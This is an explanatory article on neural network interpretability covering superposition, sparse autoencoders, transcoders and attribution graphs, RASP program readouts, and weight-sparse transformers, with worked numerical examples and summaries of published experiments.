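# Sparsity and programmatic readouts for neural network interpretability

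## Why networks are hard to read, and what sparse, discrete and programmatic mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person can check the explanation and predict where the network will fail. A network contains weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. It also produces activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute for each input. Anyone with the network's file can print all of these numbers, but a printout of a billion weights, nearly all of them nonzero, doesn't show which ones matter for a given behavior or what any activation stands for.

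A network is easier to read if most of its numbers are zero (sparsity), because few connections remain to trace. If the remaining numbers take only a handful of values, such as on and off, a person can list the cases and write them down as rules. A discrete readout describes a network's state in a finite set of values, and a programmatic readout describes the network, or one of its parts, as code that runs. Researchers have tried both on models ranging from recurrent networks with a few units to language models with billions of parameters, with much better results on the small networks.

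### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the stream as a type of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

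Layers of two kinds alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several heads, and each head multiplies the stream at every position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head scores position j for position i by the dot product of i's query with j's key, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one:

share(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)

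output(i) = Σⱼ share(i, j) vⱼ

Here dₖ is the number of entries in each key vector. The output is a weighted average of the value vectors, and another matrix maps it back into the stream. In a language model, the average includes only the current and earlier positions.

The other kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It computes σ(xW₁)W₂, where x is the stream at that position, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of σ(xW₁) is the activation of one neuron.

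After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The cross-entropy is about 0.15 if the model always gives the right token a probability of 0.86, and zero if it always gives it a probability of 1.

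### Superposition

Networks would be easier to read if each neuron represented one recognizable property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image models do, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A unit that responds to one concept is called monosemantic.

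According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because there are far more useful features than a layer has dimensions, so training gives the features overlapping directions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input, such as "this token sits inside quotation marks", though Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and don't firmly commit to any.

Take three features, A, B and C, and a layer with only two neurons. Give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

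A = (0.5, 0.87), B = (−1, 0), C = (0.5, −0.87)

When A alone is present with strength 1, the two neurons have values (0.5, 0.87). We read a feature back by taking the dot product of these values with the feature's direction. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C, and a ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving exactly 1, 0, 0. When A and B are both present, the neurons have values (−0.5, 0.87), and A and B each come back at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and all three readouts are zero.

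The first neuron has the value 0.5 when A is present and also when C is present. If A is "inside quotation marks" and C is "the text is French", someone who watches only this neuron can't tell which concept activated it, although the two neurons together do distinguish them.

Superposition reduces errors only when features are rare enough that they seldom coincide. Suppose each of the three features is present on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together on about 0.7 percent of inputs, and the readout is wrong only on those. Dedicating one neuron to A and the other to B would lose C, causing an error on the 5 percent of inputs where C is present. If each feature were present half the time, the two schemes would fail equally often.

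Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in small trained networks. Their model compresses a vector of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the model kept the two most important features and dropped the rest when every feature was always present. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never lowered the loss.

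Superposition causes interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines as a nonzero inner product between two feature directions, with positive values being the harmful ones. In the triangle above, every inner product is −0.5, and the ReLU removes the interference. Neighbors in a pentagon have a positive inner product, so activating one partly activates the other unless a negative offset cancels the effect. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this tradeoff between the number of features and interference using the matrix WᵀW, whose off-diagonal entries are small when few features share the space and substantial when many do.

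All of this is well supported for toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. The hypothesis is still the usual reason for pursuing sparsity. If an ordinary network is a compressed approximation of a larger network with few connections and one concept per unit, then recovering or training the larger network should give something easier to read.

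### Sparse weights, sparse activations, discrete values

People use "sparse" for two different properties and often assume that a third comes along with them.

Weight sparsity means that few of a network's weights are nonzero, and it is the same for every input. Activation sparsity means that few units or features are active on any one input, and which ones are active varies between inputs. In both cases, the number of nonzero entries is called L0. Discreteness limits the values each number can take, regardless of how many of the numbers are zero.

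Neither weight sparsity nor activation sparsity implies the other. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix whose only nonzero entries are the 1,000 on its diagonal is 99.9 percent zeros, but it turns an input with 1,000 nonzero entries into an output with 1,000 nonzero entries. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so most of its units are inactive for any given token, but almost all its weights are nonzero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes such models as weight-dense.

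A network whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1 is as discrete as a network can be, but it isn't sparse, because it contains no zeros. Gao and colleagues give an example of a sparse network that isn't fully discrete. They trained a transformer with mostly zero weights on Python code and found a tiny circuit (a subset of the network's units and connections that carries out one behavior) for closing nested lists. One channel of its residual stream holds the nesting depth as a magnitude, which comes from averaging over the preceding tokens and can take any value on a continuous scale. Someone can trace every connection in that circuit and still need to know the magnitude at which the next part of the network switches from "flat list" to "nested list".

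In practice, the properties often occur together. Gao and colleagues found that activations in the residual stream grew sparser as they made the weights sparser. Training tends to produce this pattern, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

Discreteness matters most for turning a network into code. A unit with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations, so a computer can list the unit's output for each one and look for a rule that fits them all. If the ten inputs are continuous, a complete table is impossible and the unit's function can only be approximated.

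### Training through a step

Discrete values make training difficult because gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to it. Suppose a switch multiplies a neuron's activation by 1 if a parameter τ is above zero and by 0 otherwise. Moving τ from −0.2 to −0.19 leaves the switch off, so the loss stays the same and the slope is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at τ = 0, where the function jumps and has no slope. Gradient descent therefore has no information about whether to turn the switch on.

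A surrogate gradient gets round this by using a different function on each pass. On the forward pass, when the network computes its output, the switch is 0 or 1. On the backward pass, when the algorithm computes slopes, it replaces the switch's slope with that of a smooth curve. If the curve is the sigmoid, which is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1, the slope at τ = −0.2 is about 0.25, so training can change τ. The crudest version, the straight-through estimator, uses a slope of 1, as if the step passed its input through unchanged. Gao and colleagues use the sigmoid version to learn which units of a network they can delete. Because the slope belongs to a function that the network does not compute, nothing guarantees that each update lowers the real loss, but the method works often enough to be useful.

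### RASP

A programmatic readout needs a language to write the program in. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), in which each operation is designed to correspond to something a transformer layer can do. A RASP program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their positions (indices), and builds new sequences of the same length.

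RASP's two main operations together correspond to an attention head. *Select* takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a table with one row per query. Each row marks the keys that satisfy the condition for that query. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the condition "key < query", the first row marks the first key, the second marks the first two and the third marks all three. *Aggregate* takes this table and a sequence of values, and averages the values at the marked positions in each row. With the values [10, 20, 30], it returns [10, 15, 20]. Everything else in a RASP program works on one position at a time, as an MLP does. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

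Here is a program that finds the most frequent token:

```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
shares     = aggregate(everywhere, onehot(tokens))
answer     = argmax(shares)
```

The condition in the first line is always true, so every position selects every position. In the second line, onehot turns each token into a list with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 elsewhere, and averaging the lists gives the share of each token. For the input "abbcb", the shares are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c. The third line picks the token with the largest share, b. This notation departs slightly from the original RASP, which keeps one value per position and would need a separate line to compute each token's share. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took transformers trained on this task and extracted three-line programs that use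 the same histogram of token shares.

### Matching outputs and describing the mechanism

A program can give the same answers as a network and still be the wrong account of how the network works. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) use three levels of description from cognitive science. The functional level describes which output goes with which input, the algorithmic level describes the steps, and the implementation level describes the weights that carry out the steps. A program that gives the same answers as a network matches it at the functional level but may use a different algorithm.

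When Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, they wrote programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the size each program called for. On seven of the tasks, the best network scored above 99.5 percent. The researchers also compared the networks' attention patterns with those the programs prescribe, and marked only one task, a token count, as a full match. In string reversal, the second-layer head followed the program, but the first-layer head differed. The program computes the string's length by averaging evenly over all positions, whereas the trained head favored the last position.

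The difference between program and network is starker for sorting. The RASP program uses two layers to count how many tokens are smaller than each token, then move each token to the place given by its count. Transformers with a single layer reached 99.0 percent accuracy on average, and 99.9 percent with a second head and a wider stream. Their attention was nearly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that the networks count how often each symbol occurs and use those counts to work out which symbol belongs at each place. This method needs a fixed alphabet, whereas the RASP program can sort any alphabet. Comparing only outputs on the test set would have made the program look like an excellent description of those networks.

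So it matters what a reported score measures. Match accuracy and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence both compare only the outputs of a program and the original model. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the two give the same prediction. The KL divergence is more detailed because it compares the model's full probability distribution P with the program's distribution Q. It sums P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t, and is zero only when the distributions are identical. If the model splits its probability 60 to 40 between two tokens and the program splits it 90 to 10, their predictions match, but the KL divergence is 0.31.

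Evidence about mechanism, or faithfulness, has to come from inside the network. One approach is to build networks whose mechanism is already known, as Lindner and colleagues do by compiling RASP programs into transformer weights. For ordinarily trained networks, the main tool is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks what stops working. The average is often the fairer choice, because setting a channel that is always near 5 to 0 puts the rest of the network in an unfamiliar state.

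Ablation can test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient or necessary for a behavior. The circuit is sufficient if the behavior survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and necessary if the behavior collapses when only the circuit is ablated. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, for instance when the network has a second copy of the same mechanism elsewhere.

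## Sparse activations: what they make readable and what they leave out

To get around superposition, researchers can design a network whose features align with single neurons, or they can separate an ordinary network's features after training. Both approaches aim for activation sparsity, with each active unit representing one concept.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried the design approach at the AI company Anthropic. They replaced the nonlinear function in a transformer's MLP layers with one that makes the neurons compete:

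SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of values arriving at the layer's neurons, and each value is multiplied by its own softmax weight. The input (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), because the two 4s get nearly all of the weight. A feature on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This pushes training toward giving a feature its own neuron.

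To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, some of the researchers rated neurons by hand, without knowing which model each one came from. A rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 text snippets that activated the neuron strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35 percent of the ordinary ones. One neuron fired on text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Three others fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans.

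The largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, gained much less, at 42 percent compared with 33 percent. That is about 25 neurons compared with 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

SoLU on its own also hurt performance, making a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that centers a vector and rescales it to a standard size, right after the SoLU. But LayerNorm gives the same output for a vector and a shrunken copy of it. For example, (1, 3) and (0.1, 0.3) both become (−1, 1). So if SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, and no strong neuron is active, LayerNorm restores the feature to full size. Later layers can still use it, but anyone looking at the neurons before the LayerNorm will hardly notice it.

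One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples and found far more unrelated text among the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the result fits with performance recovering once the network could use superposition again. Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat about the ratings too, because the strongest examples show only what a neuron responds to when it is strongly active. They no longer think this is a good guide to whether the neuron has one meaning overall.

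### The sparse autoencoder

The other approach leaves the network alone and trains a second, much simpler network on its activations. Training a transformer with mostly zero weights also makes its activations sparser, but that requires a new model, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on one that already exists. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 12, expands it into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

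z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder. Each entry of z is a latent, and its row of W_enc is the direction that the encoder detects in x. The second line is the decoder, which sums one direction per active latent, each scaled by the latent's value. The loss has one term for the reconstruction error and another, the L1 penalty, for the sum of the latents' values. The coefficient λ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers then treat each latent's direction as a candidate feature of the model.

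The two neurons from earlier store features A, B and C in directions 120 degrees apart. An autoencoder with three latents that point in these directions turns the activation (0.5, 0.87) into z = (1, 0, 0) and rebuilds it exactly. The first latent alone now shows that A is present, which previously took both neurons to tell. When A and B are both present, however, the interference between them carries over to the latents, so z is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the rebuilt vector has half the right length.

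Real autoencoders have to learn the directions from the activations alone. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the stream, and at a typical setting about 160 of them (0.2 percent) were active on a token.

We want L0 to be small, but we penalize the L1 sum instead because L0 changes in jumps, which gradient descent can't follow. L1 has a usable slope, but penalizing it shrinks the latents' values. Suppose x contains a single feature of strength a, and a latent with value z points in exactly the right direction with length 1. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 comes out as 0.

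A top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty and its loss is just the reconstruction error. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this method to a transformer trained on neural data. The drawback is that every token gets k latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. A variant called BatchTopK picks the largest latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. In all of these versions, the active latents take continuous values, unlike codebook features, which replace a vector with a few code numbers.

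### How researchers score the features

Checking 73,728 latents by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models for most of the judging. In the procedure that Korznikov and colleagues follow, GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 text passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would average 0.5. The latents of a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.90.

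Two further tests evaluate whether individual latents are useful. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new ones. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

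Averaging interpretability scores over all latents can make a sparse autoencoder seem more interpretable than it is. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In this case, a small group of unreadable latents does nearly all the reconstruction. Most of the other latents each respond to one pair of adjacent tokens, so they are almost never active but are easy to describe, and the average score would be excellent. The researchers recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

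### From features to circuits

An autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a network. To get a circuit, we also need to know how features in one layer produce features in the next through the MLP between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature is usually a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it through the MLP can give a circuit too large to read.

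A transcoder avoids the neurons altogether. It has the same encoder, sparse latents and decoder as an autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

With the transcoder in the MLP's place, connections between features are easy to compute. Let dᵢ be the direction that feature i writes into the residual stream, and eⱼ the direction that a later feature j looks for. At the same token position, the direct contribution of i to j is

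zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

If feature i has the value 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to the input of feature j. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) builds on this with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The transcoder replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model to form a replacement model. An attribution graph then traces how the features active on a prompt affect one another and the output. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, computes the direct effect of every input token and active feature on every other feature and on the output logits.

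Attention is what ties these graphs to single prompts. If feature i sits at an earlier token s and feature j at a later token t, its contribution has to pass through an attention head, and the formula gains a factor:

zᵢ · share(t, s) · (eⱼ · M dᵢ)

where M combines the head's value and output matrices. The share changes from one text to another. *Paper of the Day*, a set of reading notes on the work, describes the solution: freeze the attention shares, and the scale factors used in normalization, at the values they have on the prompt in question. What is left between features is linear, so the contributions to a feature's input simply add up.

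If an attention head gives a token a weight of 0.9 in one prompt and 0.05 in another, the edge through that head will be thick in the first graph and almost missing from the second. Neither graph will contain the computation that caused the difference. To support a claim about what the model does in general, researchers need to make graphs for many prompts and check that the same features and edges recur.

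The replacement model also matches the original only loosely. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, another set of notes on the paper, reports that the version with the largest transcoder agrees with the original model's top next token on only 50 percent of prompts. To make up the difference, an attribution graph includes error nodes, one for each piece of MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An error node can have a large effect on the output, but the graph does not show where its value came from.

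For these reasons, researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing a feature's value in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The method has spread beyond Anthropic. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### Making the connections sparse too

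Sparse features can still have dense connections. If 32 features are active before an MLP and 32 after it, each later feature may depend on every earlier one, which makes up to 1,024 connections for one token in one layer.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train against this directly. They keep the original MLP and fit two top-k autoencoders at the same time, one to its input x and one to its output y. Together these define a function from input latents to output latents: decode the input latents into x, run the MLP, and encode the result. The Jacobian J of this function is a table of slopes, in which Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes when input latent j changes slightly. The training loss adds a penalty on the table to the two reconstruction errors:

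loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

For two autoencoders with 73,728 latents each, the full table would have more than five billion entries. But at most k latents are active in each autoencoder, so at most k² entries can be nonzero, and the algorithm only has to compute those. If the penalty works, a person can describe an output feature as depending on three or four input features and ignore the others.

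However, a slope describes only small changes around one input. If an output equals ReLU(s − 1), where s is an input latent, the slope is zero at s = 0.5, yet raising s to 3 raises the output to 2. A near-zero Jacobian entry is therefore weaker evidence against a connection than a zero weight in a weight-sparse model, which rules out that connection for every input.

### Readable features in random networks

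High interpretability scores would mean more if autoencoders got low ones on networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a latent, they had a language model judge, from the latent's description, whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activate it.

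In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests that readable features can come from the input itself. In a random network, a given word enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers pass on a scrambled but consistent version of it. If the input is x = Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which is the same sparse z along new directions. An autoencoder can therefore recover the words. In a Pythia model at its initial weights, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Both features are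 readable, but the model only passed them along from its input.

Heap and colleagues found a difference that did not show up in the scores when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features, whereas in random models latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues therefore argue only that the average score can't show that autoencoders find something in trained networks, not that they find nothing.

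In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite test, using a trained language model and making parts of the autoencoder random. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, another fixed the encoder's, and a "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

The soft-frozen version did almost as well as a fully trained autoencoder. It averaged 0.88 on interpretability against 0.90, and it matched or beat the trained one on causal editing. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, was 0.79 against 0.85. But the soft-frozen version still had a lot of room to learn. Its encoder trained as usual, and a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point, in a space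 with more than 2,000 dimensions.

The fully frozen versions are the harsher test, with mixed results. Explained variance dropped to about 0.6, and causal editing scores fell from above 0.7 to around 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. On sparse probing, though, a completely random decoder reached 0.70, the same as the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents some will line up with any given concept by chance. Probing with the best of 73,728 latents looks like a poor test of whether an autoencoder has learned anything.

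Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic data with known features: 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of autoencoder captured 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them the most common. The plain top-k version recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 and top-k found 99.9 percent. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee the right features, though the top-k result shows that they can be recovered. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of the method itself.

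### A test against a simpler tool

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help with a practical task unrelated to interpretability. They chose to detect harmful requests from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They tested the detectors on datasets and jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage here because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

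The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the raw activations with weights fitted to labeled examples. It scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A detector that used the single best latent couldn't fit its training examples. A detector that used about 20 latents could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

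Part of the trouble was that the autoencoder's reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent, which the probe needed for prompts unlike its training data. Smith and colleagues fitted linear probes to the reconstructed activations x̂ instead of x. This lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the chat training. The ordinary test set would not have revealed the larger loss.

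The implications for sparse features in general are less clear. Smith and colleagues note that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do worse than a probe that can mix thousands of directions. Or the concept may be there, but current autoencoders may fail to isolate it. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The team still shifted its effort elsewhere, partly because other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using autoencoders for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods.

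*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists several successes by other researchers, who used autoencoder features to remove a bias from a classifier and, with few labeled examples, to stop a model from writing regular expressions. Each success is a single case, and the quality of the comparisons varies. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, who wrote the paper, got mostly negative results of their own. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they still consider it reasonable to work on a more ambitious kind of autoencoder, as long as nobody confuses that with thinking the current ones are great.

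Smith and colleagues found autoencoders most useful for exploring data. In an early version of their experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless set included questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. They removed this and other giveaways before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison a little unfair to the autoencoder. When exploring data, a latent only has to suggest something worth checking, so an imperfect reconstruction does little harm. The autoencoder's advantage may still be small, because Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets using simple methods without an autoencoder.

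## Training transformers whose weights are mostly zero

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers with few connections so that a person could read the weights directly, without a second network such as a sparse autoencoder. They mention a modest precedent from 2021, when Wong, Santurkar and Madry trained a network's final layer to have sparse weights to make it more interpretable. Gao and colleagues made every layer sparse, along with the token embeddings and the biases (the constants added to each unit's input).

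### Keeping only the largest weights

The model is close to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Most versions have eight layers, a residual stream 2,048 channels wide and a context of 256 tokens. Two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models wrote the Python training data, which consists of 25 billion tokens of fairly ordinary code and 10 billion of especially simple, repetitive code.

Each training step begins in the usual way. AdamW, a standard optimizer, changes every weight according to its gradient and to running averages of its past gradients. The algorithm then ranks the entries of each matrix by magnitude, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 4 and AdamW has just produced this matrix:

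```
 0.9   -0.1    0.3
 0.2   -0.7    0.1
-0.4    0.05   0.6
```

The four largest magnitudes are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, so the matrix becomes:

```
 0.9    0      0
 0     -0.7    0
-0.4    0      0.6
```

A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the algorithm still computes a gradient for every entry and AdamW keeps running averages for all of them. If later updates shrink the −0.4 to −0.02, and one update then moves the top-right entry from 0 to 0.03, the algorithm keeps the top-right entry and zeroes the other. The top-right entry has to exceed the other in magnitude within a single update, because otherwise the algorithm resets it to zero at the end of the step.

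Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries nonzero, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. In most runs, this fraction falls linearly from 100 percent to the target over the first half of training. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues got better results by stretching the decline over 80 percent of training.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, has to grow as more weights are set to zero. The researchers multiply it by 1/√L0, a factor that rises about 32-fold by the time 1 weight in 1,000 remains. Without this scaling, gradually reducing the number of nonzero weights brought no benefit. Because of a bug, the embeddings and biases went from dense to sparse in relatively few steps in the middle of training. Fixing the bug seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so the researchers left it in.

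The researchers also tried a smoother method from Louizos et al. (2018) that adds a differentiable estimate of L0 to the loss. Under a strong penalty, the model often switched off all its weights and then couldn't learn anything else. Even after they modified the method to prevent this, its loss was slightly higher than top-k's at every sparsity level.

Two changes to the architecture matter for interpreting the trained model. It uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, which preserves zeros because RMSNorm only rescales activations. For example, RMSNorm turns (0, 0, 0, 4) into (0, 0, 0, 2), while LayerNorm's centering would give (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73). The model also has a table with one score for every pair of tokens, which it uses to add a prediction based only on the latest token to the logits. This means the sparse weights don't have to memorize such pairs. The table is dense, with about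 four million entries for a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, but each entry has an obvious meaning (how likely one token is to follow another).

### Why few connections should concentrate a concept

Suppose one neuron detects that a token is inside a string, and five later neurons use this information. If the model spreads the concept over ten residual channels, the first neuron needs ten weights to write it and each of the others needs ten to read it, 60 in all. If the concept is on one channel, six weights are enough. An ordinary network can use the extra 54 weights without taking them from other computations. In a network with a fixed number of nonzero weights, using them leaves fewer for other computations, so training can lower the loss by putting the concept on one channel.

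The models need to be wide as well as sparse because giving each concept its own channel requires many channels. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to train networks with many more neurons than usual, each with a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

Sparse weights discourage superposition but don't guarantee its absence. In the circuits for more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still often found a concept spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. The models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while a large sparse autoencoder has millions of latents. Or a small amount of superposition may be the best use of the weights, in which case widening the model further wouldn't remove it.

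### Capability against circuit size

Sparsity makes a model worse at predicting text, so any gain in readability has to be weighed against the loss in capability. Gao and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss. To measure readability, they prune the model on each of 20 small Python tasks to the smallest circuit they can find that still reaches a loss of 0.15, then take the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts. At equal pretraining loss, circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those from a dense one.

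Lowering L0 at a fixed width raised the loss and shrank the circuits. This moves a model along a frontier, the curve of the best loss available at each circuit size. Widening the model at a fixed L0 both lowered the loss and shrank the circuits, so the frontier itself moved.

A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with 40,960 nonzero weights has an average of 40 per row. If the width doubles and the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the matrix has four times as many entries and each row averages 20 nonzero weights, so each channel has fewer connections to trace. The wider matrix can also represent more functions, because the nonzero weights can be in more places. Recording which entries are nonzero takes on the order of L0 · log N bits, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of entries, so quadrupling N adds about two bits per nonzero weight.

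By contrast, training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. Improving a model therefore doesn't necessarily make it easier to interpret, even at the same sparsity.

The frontier comes from one kind of data and from tasks that the researchers designed themselves. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple English stories. In two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. In a third task, choosing between a period and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

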